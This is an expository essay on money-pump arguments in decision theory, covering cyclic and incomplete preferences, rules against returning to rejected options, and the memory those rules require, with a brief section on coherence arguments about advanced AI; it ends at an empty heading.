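# Rules against trading back to a rejected option, and the memory they require

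## How a circle of preferences is exploited, and the simplest defence

A money pump is a series of offers that makes an agent (any person, firm or computer program that makes choices) pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences. If someone willingly accepts each of a trader's swaps but ends up with what they started with, minus a fee, something seems to be wrong with their preferences. The agent could change its preferences, but a much simpler remedy is to keep them and add a rule about the past, such as never going back to something it has given up. This rule only works if the agent remembers what it gave up, and some AI systems retain nothing from one decision to the next.

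The classic example dates from 1955. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S., who can have one of three jobs from a "cynical department head": full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. would rather be a full professor than an associate, since the prestige outweighs $500. For the same reason he would rather be an associate than an assistant. But between full professor and assistant the difference is $1,000, and at that price he would rather have the money. Each judgement looks sensible taken alone. The department head sees his chance. For $25 he lets Mr. S. have the associate post instead of the assistant post, and for another $25 the full professorship. Then, as Mr. S. walks away satisfied, he calls him back: surely he would rather be an assistant professor, and that can be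 arranged too. (The three philosophers credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.)

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a $20 bribe and an agent who starts with the full professorship (A). The agent prefers A to the associate post (B), B to the assistant post (C), and C to A.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Preference behind the swap | Fees so far |
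|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C over A | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | B over C | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | A over B | $60 |

After one round, the agent holds the contract it started with and is $60 poorer. After ten rounds it has lost $600, which is 12 per cent of the salary in that contract. In general, a circle of n options with a fee of f per swap costs the agent n × f per round, and the losses grow without limit as long as the agent keeps the same preferences as it gets poorer.

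The trader needs to charge for only one swap. In what Gustafsson treats as the standard money pump, the first two swaps, from A to C and from C to B, are free. The third takes the agent from B to A−, which is A with a little less money. The agent could have kept A by refusing to trade.

In their 1955 paper, Davidson and his co-authors raised another objection before they mentioned bribes. A rational choice, they said, picks an option to which the chooser prefers nothing else on offer, and Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have one of the others. They added the department head and the bribes to make this problem obvious. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, insists on this order. On her reading, Mr. S.'s choices are inconsistent whether or not anybody charges him for them, and the lost money only puts a price on the inconsistency.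 So a rule that stops the payments may leave the original objection unanswered. Whether that matters depends on the argument's purpose, which could be to judge Mr. S.'s rationality or to predict whether agents like him can survive among traders.

### The terms

An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it would choose X over Y and would pay some small amount to do so. Without the payment condition, Mr. S. could escape every money pump by preferring never to pay for anything. Gustafsson reasons that someone who really prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, perhaps a tiny one, and would therefore pay a fee smaller than that margin.

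A souring of A, written A−, is an option exactly like A except that it is worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as costing a penny more. An agent that strictly prefers A to B will therefore still prefer some A− to B. The trader sells this A− in the third swap.

Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that run in a circle. They can arise without greed or confusion. Gustafsson's other example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the cup with less sugar when two cups taste the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

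An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Its preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one such gap. A small bonus to one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two copies of the same newspaper will take whichever is a penny cheaper. But if an agent is undecided between an apple and an orange, and stays just as undecided when the orange becomes a penny cheaper, it has a preferential gap. Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent from A to B and then to A−, even though it does not prefer what it receives in either trade, so they call for a somewhat different rule.

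A utility function gives each option a number, and an agent with a utility function always chooses the option with the higher number. No utility function fits Mr. S, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, so A's number would have to be higher than itself. No utility function fits the undecided fruit-eater either, because two numbers are either different, in which case the agent has a preference, or equal, in which case adding a penny to one option would make the agent prefer it. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This sum is the option's expected utility, and an agent that always chooses the option with the highest sum is an expected-utility maximizer.

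### Why the circle came to matter for AI

Omohundro (2008) predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. He explained why in a talk on the same paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Other agents have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection tend to remove the ones that competitors are already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody has found yet. He held that removing them all would leave an expected-utility maximizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a similar argument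 in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In his example, he pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then trades the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge, which leaves him with the slice he began with and a penny less.

We can use this to predict what advanced AI will be like only if three claims are true, and philosophers have objected to all three.

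A money-pump argument for expected-utility theory needs a money pump against every way of failing to maximize expected utility, and there is one against circular preferences. But the theory also rests on a condition called Continuity, which says roughly that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome can be worth running for a modest gain. Gustafsson, who defends the whole theory, has only what he describes as "almost a money-pump argument" for Continuity. An agent who violates it pays a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss.

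Advanced AI systems may keep some exploitable preferences. Making preferences consistent takes effort and computation, and it helps only if someone nearby knows about the circle, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. Fraud and threats work just as well on an agent with consistent preferences. Company boards still decide by majority vote, even though a majority of three directors can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X when each director is consistent. Omohundro concluded that advanced AI systems would end up free of exploitable preferences, but he had the machine remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive", and his conclusion gives that condition too little weight.

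Lastly, it must be informative to learn that a system acts as if it maximized expected utility, and it is informative only if we restrict what utilities can be assigned to. Without a restriction, we can describe even Mr. S. as a maximizer by supposing that he puts a high value on being an assistant professor at ten o'clock, a higher one on being an associate professor at five past, and so on around the desk. To predict what a system will do from the theory, we have to know already what sort of thing the system cares about.

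A weaker conclusion survives all this, which is that AI systems face some pressure to stop losing money in the ways that others actually exploit. An agent can relieve that pressure without acquiring a utility function if it can find a smaller change that stops the losses.

### Not going back

The simplest repair is a rule against going back to an option the agent gave up. In the standard money pump, the agent starts with A, swaps it for C, and then swaps C for B. The rule allows both swaps because the agent has not held either new option before. The trader then offers A−. The agent gave up A in the first swap, and A− is only A at a worse price, so it refuses and keeps B, having paid nothing.

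If the trader charges $20 for every swap, the rule limits how much the agent can lose. Each swap permanently removes one more option, so in a circle of n options the agent can make at most n − 1 swaps. Mr. S. would lose $40 and then stop, whereas without the rule he would have lost $600 by the end of the tenth round and would still be paying.

The obvious alternative defence is foresight. The myopic agent in the standard pump treats each offer as if no other would follow. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. It would accept A− for B at the end, so accepting the second swap would leave it with A−, while refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C, so it will refuse the second swap. Its first choice is therefore between C and A, and it takes C without paying. This defence works if the agent knows the full list of offers,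 but Gustafsson shows that it fails when the trader changes their order. In one of his versions, the trader first offers A− for A. If the agent refuses, he will offer B, and if it refuses that, C. An agent with foresight works out that refusing A− would leave it with B in the end. Since it prefers A− to B, it accepts the first offer and pays.

An agent can follow a rule against returning to a rejected option without predicting later offers, because the rule depends only on past choices. Taken literally, though, the rule doesn't stop this last trader, because the agent who pays for A− still holds A and hasn't given up anything. The rule's effect therefore depends on what counts as going back. Even in the standard pump, it worked only because the agent treated A− as a return to A. An agent who took the wording literally could accept A− as an option it had never held before.

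The rule also requires the agent to act against a strict preference, which many philosophers regard as irrational in itself. When the agent refused A−, it was holding B, and it prefers A− to B. It also ended up worse off by its own standards, because it started with A and ended with B, and it prefers A to B. However, every stopping place in a circle is open to some objection of this kind.

A more ordinary problem is that the rule also stops people who have good reasons to go back. Suppose that Mr. S., having exchanged the full professorship for the assistant post, learns that the college means to abolish all its assistant posts next year. He should obviously try to get the first contract back, but the rule forbids it. Davidson and colleagues said they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he turned out to have changed his mind about the full and assistant posts after his first two choices.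 The bare rule has no such exception, because it depends only on what he held, regardless of why he gave it up.

Piper describes two older defences of Mr. S and points out that both require him to remember the past. In Frederick Schick's, he looks back over his choices, notices the pattern and stops. In Edward McClennen's, he resolves at the time of choosing to stand by his choice, and later keeps to that resolve. Piper concludes that an agent without the ability to remember and plan accordingly cannot choose rationally at all. That seems too strong, because an agent with a fixed utility function needs no memory to escape the pump. Every swap it accepts raises its utility, even after the fee, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started with less money.

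The agent with a circle has no such protection. When the third offer comes, it can see that it holds B and is being offered A−, which it prefers. The reason to refuse is that it once held A, but neither contract contains that fact. Unless the agent has kept a record of what it gave up, or can consult someone else's, it will pay.

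## What the rule must forbid to stop a cycle

Even an agent with a perfect memory needs to know what counts as going back. Suppose it remembers everything it has ever held or refused, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could follow any of these rules:

- The exact no-return rule: never accept an option that the agent has held before.
- The no-worse-return rule: never accept an option that is the same as, or a souring of, one that the agent has held before, including the one it holds now.
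- The turned-down rule: having turned down X, never choose anything strictly dispreferred to X. An agent turns X down when it refuses an offer of X and also when it gives X up in a swap.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the turned-down rule in *There are no coherence theorems* for agents with preferential gaps, but we can also test it on circular preferences. In the table, the trader offers C, then B, then A−, each in exchange for what the agent currently holds. The agent follows its preferences wherever its rule allows.

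| Offer | Exact no-return rule | No-worse-return rule | Turned-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses, because B is worse than A |
| A− | Accepts, because it has never held A− | Refuses, because A− is a souring of A | May neither accept A− nor keep C |
| Final holding | A− | B | Nothing that the rule permits |

The exact no-return rule is useless here because the trader can get around it by changing the price by a penny. He may not even need to do that. An agent that cares about money could describe what it holds as a contract plus its remaining money, and under that description it never holds the same thing twice while it keeps paying. For example, when Mr. S. returns to his full professorship $60 poorer, he would count as holding something new, so the rule would not forbid the trade.

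The turned-down rule has the opposite problem, because it can forbid every available option. The agent gives up A for C and then has to refuse B, because it prefers A to B. When the trader offers A−, the agent can't accept, because A− is worse than A, and it can't keep C, because C is worse than the B it has just refused.

A different route through the offers wouldn't have helped. If the agent had kept A from the start, it would have turned down C, which it prefers to A. If it had accepted B and either stopped there or gone on to A−, it would have ended with something worse than A. In any circle, each option is worse than some other option, so once the agent has turned them all down, it has nothing left to choose. The turned-down rule therefore requires strict preferences to be acyclic, meaning that they never run in a circle. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal study of agents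 with preferential gaps, mostly assumes a strong form of this condition.

Acyclic preferences are not quite enough if the agent decides on each offer as it comes. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It may swap A for C, since it doesn't prefer A to C. If the trader then offers B, the agent must refuse, because B is worse than the A it gave up. But having refused B, it can't choose C, which is worse still. This can't happen if its strict preferences are transitive, because it would then prefer A to C and refuse the first swap.

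Of the three rules, only the no-worse-return rule both stops the trader and leaves an agent with circular preferences an option it may choose. But it works only if the agent recognises A− as a version of A.

### When an option counts as the same

The dean could retype contract A on blue paper, call it contract D and charge $20 for it. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Nobody has a reason to care about the colour of the paper, so buying contract D would leave the agent with contract A and $20 less, and the agent should refuse it.

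Gustafsson needs this test to answer a different manoeuvre. An agent might claim to prefer A− to B but also to prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". It could then refuse to pay in the end and still claim that its preferences are cyclic. But if agents may label options however they like, every series of choices counts as consistent. The no-worse-return rule would also forbid nothing, because an agent could accept any option by calling it new.

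Sometimes what an agent turned down changes what it has. Gustafsson discusses John Broome's example of someone who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home when those are the only two options. Staying at home is cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Gustafsson answers that this person may care about the cowardice but not about the alternative as such. So we should distinguish "at home and a coward" from "at home and not a coward", and an agent following the no-worse-return rule could treat them as different options without evading it.

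Gustafsson's coffee drinker shows that failing to taste a difference between two cups doesn't make them the same option. Coffee with one lump of sugar tastes the same as coffee with two, and two lumps taste the same as three, but one lump tastes plainly different from three. Gustafsson therefore compares the cups indirectly. One lump can be told apart from three and two lumps can't, so one lump and two are detectably different. All three cups then count as separate options, and the no-worse-return rule treats them like the three contracts.

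A cleverer dean could add a parking space worth $1 to contract A and cut the salary by $20. The agent likes this contract less than A, but it isn't a souring of A, because a souring must be worse in one respect and identical in all others. In later rounds he could add a better chair, then a brass nameplate, and each addition would count as a new option. A contract that is both worse paid and slower to start would also escape the rule, because it is worse in two respects. Refusing everything worse than A would go too far, because the agent would then have to refuse B as well. The agent would do better to put a price on small extras like these, treat the new contract as A plus or minus some money, and refuse it if the total is no better than a version of A it has already held.

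A contributor to the online discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that a money-pump argument also assumes options coarse enough for an agent to trade one away and later get it back. If no two options were ever the same, nobody could show that an agent had paid for something it could have kept. That may be a fair reply to a philosopher who accuses the agent of inconsistency, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to keep its money.

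### How much the agent can still lose

The no-worse-return rule limits the agent's losses but does not eliminate them. Options are of the same kind if they differ only in how much the agent has paid. If there are n kinds and every swap costs money, an agent that returned to a kind it had already held would have less money than before, so the rule forbids the return. The agent can therefore make at most n − 1 swaps, the same limit as in a circle of n options, whatever prices the trader sets. If no swap costs more than f, the agent loses at most (n − 1) × f.

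The trader can't exceed this limit by sometimes handing money back. The rule lets the agent return to a kind only if it now has more money than on every earlier visit, so any loop in its history left it richer. If we remove all the loops, the remaining path visits each kind at most once, so it contains at most n − 1 swaps and costs at most (n − 1) × f. Restoring the loops can only reduce the total loss.

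For three contracts the limit is two swaps, but cycles can be much longer. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) constructs one with a hundred options, which the agent compares in a hundred respects. Each option is better than the one before it in 99 respects, but the first is also better than the last in 99. An agent that prefers whichever option wins on most respects will move from the first to the last in 99 swaps. At $20 a swap, it will have paid $1,980 for an option that is worse than its original in 99 respects. The no-worse-return rule stops the agent only at this point, after allowing all 99 swaps.

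Goods that come in quantities raise the limit further. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty imagines an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, and a customer, Jones, who prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. She starts with a pint of each. Mr Whippee offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate, and charges her for the exchange. After the three swaps she again has a pint of each, but less money.

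If Jones applies the no-worse-return rule to single pints, she can't make the first swap, because she already has a pint of strawberry. If she applies it to her whole stock, she makes two swaps and stops with one pint of strawberry and two of chocolate.

But suppose she starts with ten pints of each. There are 496 ways to divide thirty pints among three flavours, so the limit is 495 paid swaps. Mr Whippee can easily get sixty by turning her ten vanillas into strawberries, then her twenty strawberries into chocolates, then her thirty chocolates into vanillas, one pint at a time. She never has the same stock twice. An agent with divisible goods should probably apply the rule to each good separately, even though this will sometimes stop it from buying more of something it likes.

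Dougherty designed the case to show that Jones should accept every swap whatever she does about the others. He assumes that her decisions don't affect one another, which would be true if she chose only by her preferences. But if she follows the no-worse-return rule, they do affect one another, because she can't later go back to a stock she has accepted.

### A trader who repeats his offers

In the standard money pump, the trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses an offer, so an agent that reasons backwards from the last offer can take C and stop trading. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight protects an agent in this way, but in 1997 he found a pump that works even against an agent with foresight.

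His trader is persistent. He makes exactly three offers, and the agent knows this. If the agent refuses an offer, he makes the same one again; if it accepts, he moves on to the next option in the circle. In a simplified version where only the swap from B to A− costs anything, the agent's final holding depends only on how many of the three offers it accepts:

| Swaps accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
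| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A− |

The agent prefers each holding in this table to the one above it. It will accept the last offer, whatever it holds, because no more offers follow. Knowing this, it also accepts the offer before, since refusing would only leave it with a holding it likes less. The same reasoning applies to the opening offer. The agent therefore makes all three swaps and pays for A, even though it foresaw the whole sequence.

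Rabinowicz proves that this works for any number of options and any number of rounds, as long as the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference. Having a sensible way to choose from all the options at once doesn't help the agent either, because the trader offers only two at a time.

The no-worse-return rule changes the last line of the table. The agent can't accept A−, so it can make at most two swaps, ending with B. If it refuses C at first, the trader offers C again and the agent still has time to reach B. In Rabinowicz's own version, every swap has a fee, so the agent pays two fees, which is the n − 1 limit for three options.

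Rabinowicz didn't conclude that circular preferences are irrational. He compares a person at different times to a married couple who share their property. Suppose the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can then take the couple from x to y with her consent, from y to z with his, and, for a fee, back to x with hers. Neither of them has circular preferences. They would do better if they coordinated, but Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires either of them to do so, and he takes the same view of a single person's choices at different times.

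### A trader who asks for the money first

Critics of backward reasoning have a reply to the persistent trader. To decide on the opening offer, the agent must predict what it would do after refusing. But if refusing is irrational, an agent that had refused would have evidence that it doesn't always choose rationally, and might stop trusting its predictions. Rabinowicz answered that over a short series of choices, the agent could treat a past lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replied that one mistake might be enough to shake some agents' confidence, and that two in a row would look like more than coincidence.

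Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid most of this dispute with the Upfront Money Pump. This is the series in which the agent is offered A− in exchange for A, then B, and then C, until it accepts an offer or has refused all three.

Their argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that refusing A− is rational. On that assumption, a rational agent can reach the offer of B and still trust itself to choose rationally from there. Suppose that refusing B is also rational. The agent then expects to reach the offer of C and accept it, since it prefers C to A. But it prefers B to C, so it should have accepted B. Refusing A− therefore leads to B, and since the agent prefers A− to B, refusing A− is irrational, which contradicts the assumption. The argument never requires the agent to trust itself after an irrational choice, which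 is what the critics objected to.

For a longer cycle, the trader first offers a worse version of the option the agent already holds, then offers the remaining options in order down the cycle. An agent with foresight will again pay immediately.

The no-worse-return rule also covers the agent's current option, so an agent that follows it refuses A−. The agent then expects that if it refuses B, it will accept C at the end. It prefers B to C, so it accepts B and ends one place below the option it started with. The same happens in a longer cycle.

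The rule makes the biggest difference in what Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. They assume that the agent will always pay one cent more for the better of two neighbouring options, however much both cost. The agent already has A, and the trader opens by offering it A for $1,000,000.02. After each refusal, he offers the next option in the cycle for a cent less, so B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. Reasoning backwards from that last offer, the agent prefers C for one cent to keeping A for free, B for two cents to C for one, A for three cents to B for two, and so on up to the opening offer, which it accepts, paying over a million dollars for what it already had.

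Under the no-worse-return rule, the agent can't buy A at any price. It still expects to accept B for two cents if the series of offers gets that far. Before then, the trader can only offer B at a higher price, or C, which the agent likes less than B. The agent therefore refuses a hundred million offers and then buys B for two cents. With A removed, only the preference for B over C remains, so the trader can't lead the agent in a cycle.

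### What the agent gives up

The table shows the agent's final holding with the rule alone, with foresight alone, and with both. An agent without foresight treats every offer as if it were the last.

| Series of offers | Neither | Foresight only | No-worse-return rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A−, ending at a refusal | A− | C | B | A |
| C, B, A−, with refused offers repeated | A− | A− | B | B |
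| A−, B, C, ending at an acceptance | C | A− | C | B |

An agent that follows the rule never ends with A−, but it often ends with B, which it likes less than A−. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that simply pays the penny gets A−, which the rule-following agent would rather have than B. Foresight doesn't always help either. Against the same trader, a rule-following agent that considers only the current offer ends with C, which it prefers to its original A, while one that thinks ahead ends with B, which it likes less than A.

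So the rule has a real drawback. Still, ending with B is different from ending with A−. A− is the agent's original option, A, with less money, and is better than A in no respect. B is a different job that pays more than A but has less prestige. The trader also gets money for nothing from the agent that ends with A−, whereas he has to hand over contract B to get contract A from the agent that ends with B.

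We can state this difference using only the agent's preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule for choosing from a whole menu when preferences are cyclic. The rule excludes an option X if the menu contains some Y that the agent prefers both to X and to everything the agent likes less than X. On a menu of A, A−, B and C, this excludes A−, because the agent prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option it likes less than A−. B survives. The agent prefers A to B, but it prefers B to C and doesn't prefer A to C. A and C survive for similar reasons.

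The Uncovered-Choice Rule alone wouldn't protect the agent, because the menu shrinks as the agent trades. By the time the trader offers A− for B, the agent can no longer keep A, and without A on the menu, the rule doesn't exclude A−. The no-worse-return rule works because the agent still compares A− with the A it used to have.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz make a similar distinction when they reject a money pump devised by the philosopher John Cantwell. In it, the agent always ends up paying for something it could have had free, though not necessarily for what it started with. They see no clear sense in which such an agent has been exploited, since it might even be better off than before and perhaps nobody has profited at its expense. By that standard, an agent that moves from A to B and stops has not been exploited either. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden showed more generally in *On money pumps*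 (2001) that behaviour that meets none of the usual consistency conditions can still be invulnerable to money pumps.

The rule can't make the agent accept a gain, because it consists only of prohibitions. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* takes a case from Rabinowicz (2001) in which the agent holds A, and a trader offers B, then C, then A+, which is A with some extra money. Any refusal ends the series. If the agent accepted every offer, it would get the extra money for nothing. But it prefers C to A+, so it knows it would refuse the last swap. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would refuse that swap too. Accepting the first would then leave it with B, and it prefers A to B, so it refuses at the start. It turns the money down even though the no-worse-return rule allows all three swaps, since A+ is neither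 the same as anything the agent has held nor a souring of it.

Lotteries are a more serious problem. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a trader who deals with an agent holding a ticket that will pay A, B or C with equal chances. The agent can pay him a penny to leave and let it keep the ticket. If it refuses, he waits for the draw, then offers C to an agent that drew A, A to one that drew B, and B to one that drew C, each time for two pennies. The agent's preferences lead it to accept any of these swaps. So, before the draw, an agent that refuses to pay the penny still has equal chances of ending up with A, B or C, but is certain to lose two pennies.

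An agent with foresight and no rule pays the penny, but one that follows the no-worse-return rule refuses, because the ticket minus a penny is a souring of the ticket it holds. Suppose it holds A after the draw and the trader offers C for two pennies. The agent has never held C, so the rule allows the swap, and it loses two pennies instead of the one it would have lost without the rule. If it counted holding a chance of C as having held C, it would refuse every swap and pay nothing. But then anyone who had once held a ticket for a prize could never buy that prize later, however much they wanted it.

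## Rules for agents that cannot rank some of their options

The turned-down rule can rule out every option for an agent with circular preferences, but Thornley designed it for agents with preferential gaps. These agents have consistent preferences but can't rank some pairs of options, and a trader can use those pairs to take their money.

In an example of Thornley's, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. It does prefer the egg to the egg minus a dollar. Suppose it owns the egg and a trader offers to swap the album for it. The agent has no reason to refuse, so it may well accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. Again the agent has no reason to refuse, because it can't rank the album against the egg minus a dollar. If it accepts, it has paid a dollar for an egg it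 already owned. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this series of trades the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

### A loss that the agent merely allows

Unlike Mr. S., who preferred each contract on offer to the one he held, the owner of the egg never prefers what the trader offers. It could keep the egg, or swap and then keep the album, without going against its preferences. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the trader at every step. The egg pump is non-forcing, because the agent may rationally go along but could just as rationally stop. If it stops after swapping the egg for the album, the trader doesn't get the dollar he hoped for. Gustafsson thinks that being non-forcing makes the pump an implausible way to exploit anyone.

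But the trader could keep making offers. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it can't rank what it holds and what he offers. On average, he has to offer the album twice before the agent accepts it, and then the egg twice. He makes an average of one dollar for every four offers, and he can continue as long as a dollar is too little to settle the choice. So the agent's losses have no limit, just as they had none in a circle, even though no coin toss went against a preference.

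The economist Mandler gives people the same warning in *Economics without Preferences*. They still have to choose when they can't form a preference, but choosing arbitrarily endangers goals they are clear about, such as having more money. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore needs a policy for those cases. It has an advantage over Mr. S., since a policy that only fills gaps needn't override any preference.

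### Thornley's rule and his proof

When the agent traded the egg for the album, it turned down the egg. Thornley's rule says "I will not choose any option that I strictly disprefer to X", where X is here the egg. The agent strictly disprefers A− to the egg, so it must now refuse A− and keep the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to the album.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, whatever series of offers it faces, provided that:

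- its strict preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- it knows in advance what offers it will get;
- it can reason backwards from the last offer.

He defends the last two conditions by pointing out that if an agent loses money because it didn't know what was coming, or couldn't work it out, we can blame its ignorance or reasoning rather than its preferences.

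His proof uses a two-stage choice. The agent can take A and stop, or go on and choose between B and C. The danger is that it goes on and the rule then makes it take whichever of B and C it likes less.

1. The agent saw both stages in advance. If it had preferred A to both B and C, it would have taken A. Since it went on, at least one of B and C is not worse than A.
2. Suppose the rule now makes it act against a preference. Then the rule must forbid one option, say B, because B is worse than A. That leaves C, and the agent prefers B to C.
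3. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.
4. Both B and C are therefore worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning works for longer menus. If the rule forbids an option, it also forbids everything worse, because the agent turned down something better than all of them. So the agent never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one.

The proof relies mainly on transitivity. It needs foresight only to ensure that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album without reading the contract, and the small print lets the trader take the album back the next day and offer a choice between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two dollars. The rule forbids both, because both are worse than the egg the agent gave up. An agent that had read the contract would have seen that every outcome of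 the swap was worse than keeping the egg. One that hadn't read it has to break the rule, and should take the egg minus one dollar.

### Following the rule one offer at a time

Thornley's excuse for the ignorant agent is fair if we are judging its preferences, but a trader can still take its money. Real agents seldom know what the next offer will be, but they can follow the turned-down rule without knowing, as long as they can always keep what they have and their strict preferences are transitive.

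Suppose the agent considers each offer as it comes. It accepts anything it strictly prefers to what it holds and refuses anything it likes strictly less. If it prefers neither, it may accept or refuse, unless the rule forbids the swap. We can show that the agent never prefers anything it has turned down to what it now holds. This is true at the start, when it has turned nothing down. Now suppose the agent holds H and someone offers it X.

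- **It prefers X to H.** It swaps, and H joins the options it has turned down. The agent doesn't prefer H to X. Nor can it prefer some earlier reject Y to X, because it would then prefer Y to X and X to H, and so Y to H, which the fact rules out. The rule therefore allows the swap, and the fact remains true.
- **It prefers H to X.** It refuses, and X joins the rejects. Since it prefers H to X, the fact remains true.
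- **It prefers neither.** If it prefers some earlier reject to X, the rule forbids the swap and the agent keeps H. Otherwise it can swap or not. Whichever of H and X it turns down, it doesn't prefer that option to the one it has, so the fact remains true here too.

The first case shows that the rule never blocks a trade the agent strictly prefers. The fact also guarantees that keeping H is always permissible, so the agent, unlike Mr. S., can't run out of choices. The fact still holds when the offers stop, so the agent can't end up with a souring of anything it held or refused.

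Refusals matter here as much as past holdings. In what Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the trader begins as before by offering the album for the egg. If the agent accepts, he offers A− for the album. If it refuses, he offers B−, the album minus a dollar, for the egg. An agent that refused the album and then took B− would have paid a dollar more for the album than if it had accepted the first offer. The no-worse-return rule allows this because the agent never held the album, but the turned-down rule forbids it because the agent refused the album and prefers it to B−.

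The turned-down rule also limits fees more tightly than the no-worse-return rule does. For example, a collector has a hundred keepsakes to choose from and can't rank any two unless their prices differ by more than $50. A trader charges a dollar a swap and always offers a keepsake the collector hasn't had before. The no-worse-return rule lets the collector make all ninety-nine swaps and pay $99. Under the turned-down rule, the collector has to stop after fifty, because the next swap would bring the total to $51 and the collector prefers the first keepsake to any other that costs $51 more. In general, the total fees can't be so high that the agent would prefer the first option without the fees to the last option with them.

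### Staying with what one has

Under the simpler status-quo rule, the agent trades only for an option it strictly prefers to the one it holds. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this rule for agents with preferential gaps. He pictures such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose the agent holds the egg, and one member prefers the egg while another prefers the album. The first member vetoes the swap to the album, so the trader never gets to offer the egg back.

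Mandler describes people in nearly the same way. Someone with conflicting attitudes may decide to give up the status quo only if all of those attitudes favour the change. He presents this as the most obvious way for people without a preference to protect themselves. He also uses it to explain the status quo bias that behavioural economists often find, which he regards as sensible caution rather than irrationality.

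On Mandler's account, people often have a band of prices for a good rather than a single price. Someone might pay up to $100 for an album but refuse to sell it for less than $300. At $200 they would neither buy nor sell. Mandler notes that when people value the environment, they put the harm from a little more pollution far above the benefit of a little less. Conventional theory, in which people trade goods off smoothly at the margin, has trouble explaining such answers, but we would expect them from people who won't trade until they are sure.

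The status-quo rule suits an agent with a poor memory because the agent only has to compare the offer with what it holds. If its strict preferences are transitive, it also obeys the turned-down rule, so it gets all of that rule's protection without keeping a record. Every swap it makes is a strict improvement, so it prefers its present holding to everything it has given up. Nor can it prefer an option it once refused to its present holding. Its present holding is at least as good as what it held at the time of the refusal, so it would have preferred the refused option then too, and accepted it.

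An agent that follows the status-quo rule can miss out on gains, though. Suppose it holds the egg and a trader offers the album for it. If the agent accepts, a second trader will offer A+, which is the egg plus a dollar, for the album. The agent refuses the album because it doesn't strictly prefer it to the egg, so it never gets the chance to trade for A+. This is called the single-sweetening money pump, although the agent only misses a dollar it could have gained and loses no money. In Wentworth's committee, both members prefer A+ to the egg, but the one who likes eggs vetoes the first trade, so the committee keeps an option that both members consider worse.

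Knowing about the second trader doesn't help an agent that strictly follows the status-quo rule, because the agent compares its next holding only with its present one and ignores where the swap leads. The turned-down rule doesn't require the agent to take the album either, because nobody has yet offered A+ and so the agent hasn't turned it down. The agent may reach A+ by luck, since the rule allows both steps, but it may just as well keep the egg.

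How bad this is depends on what the agent knew. Thornley compares an agent that misses A+ because it couldn't foresee it to a person who doesn't buy what turns out to be the winning lottery ticket. Nobody would call that person's preferences defective. An agent that foresaw A+ and still kept the egg has less of an excuse. Thornley therefore adds a forward-looking rule. Under it, an agent shouldn't settle for anything strictly worse than an option it will be able to have later.

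### Looking both ways

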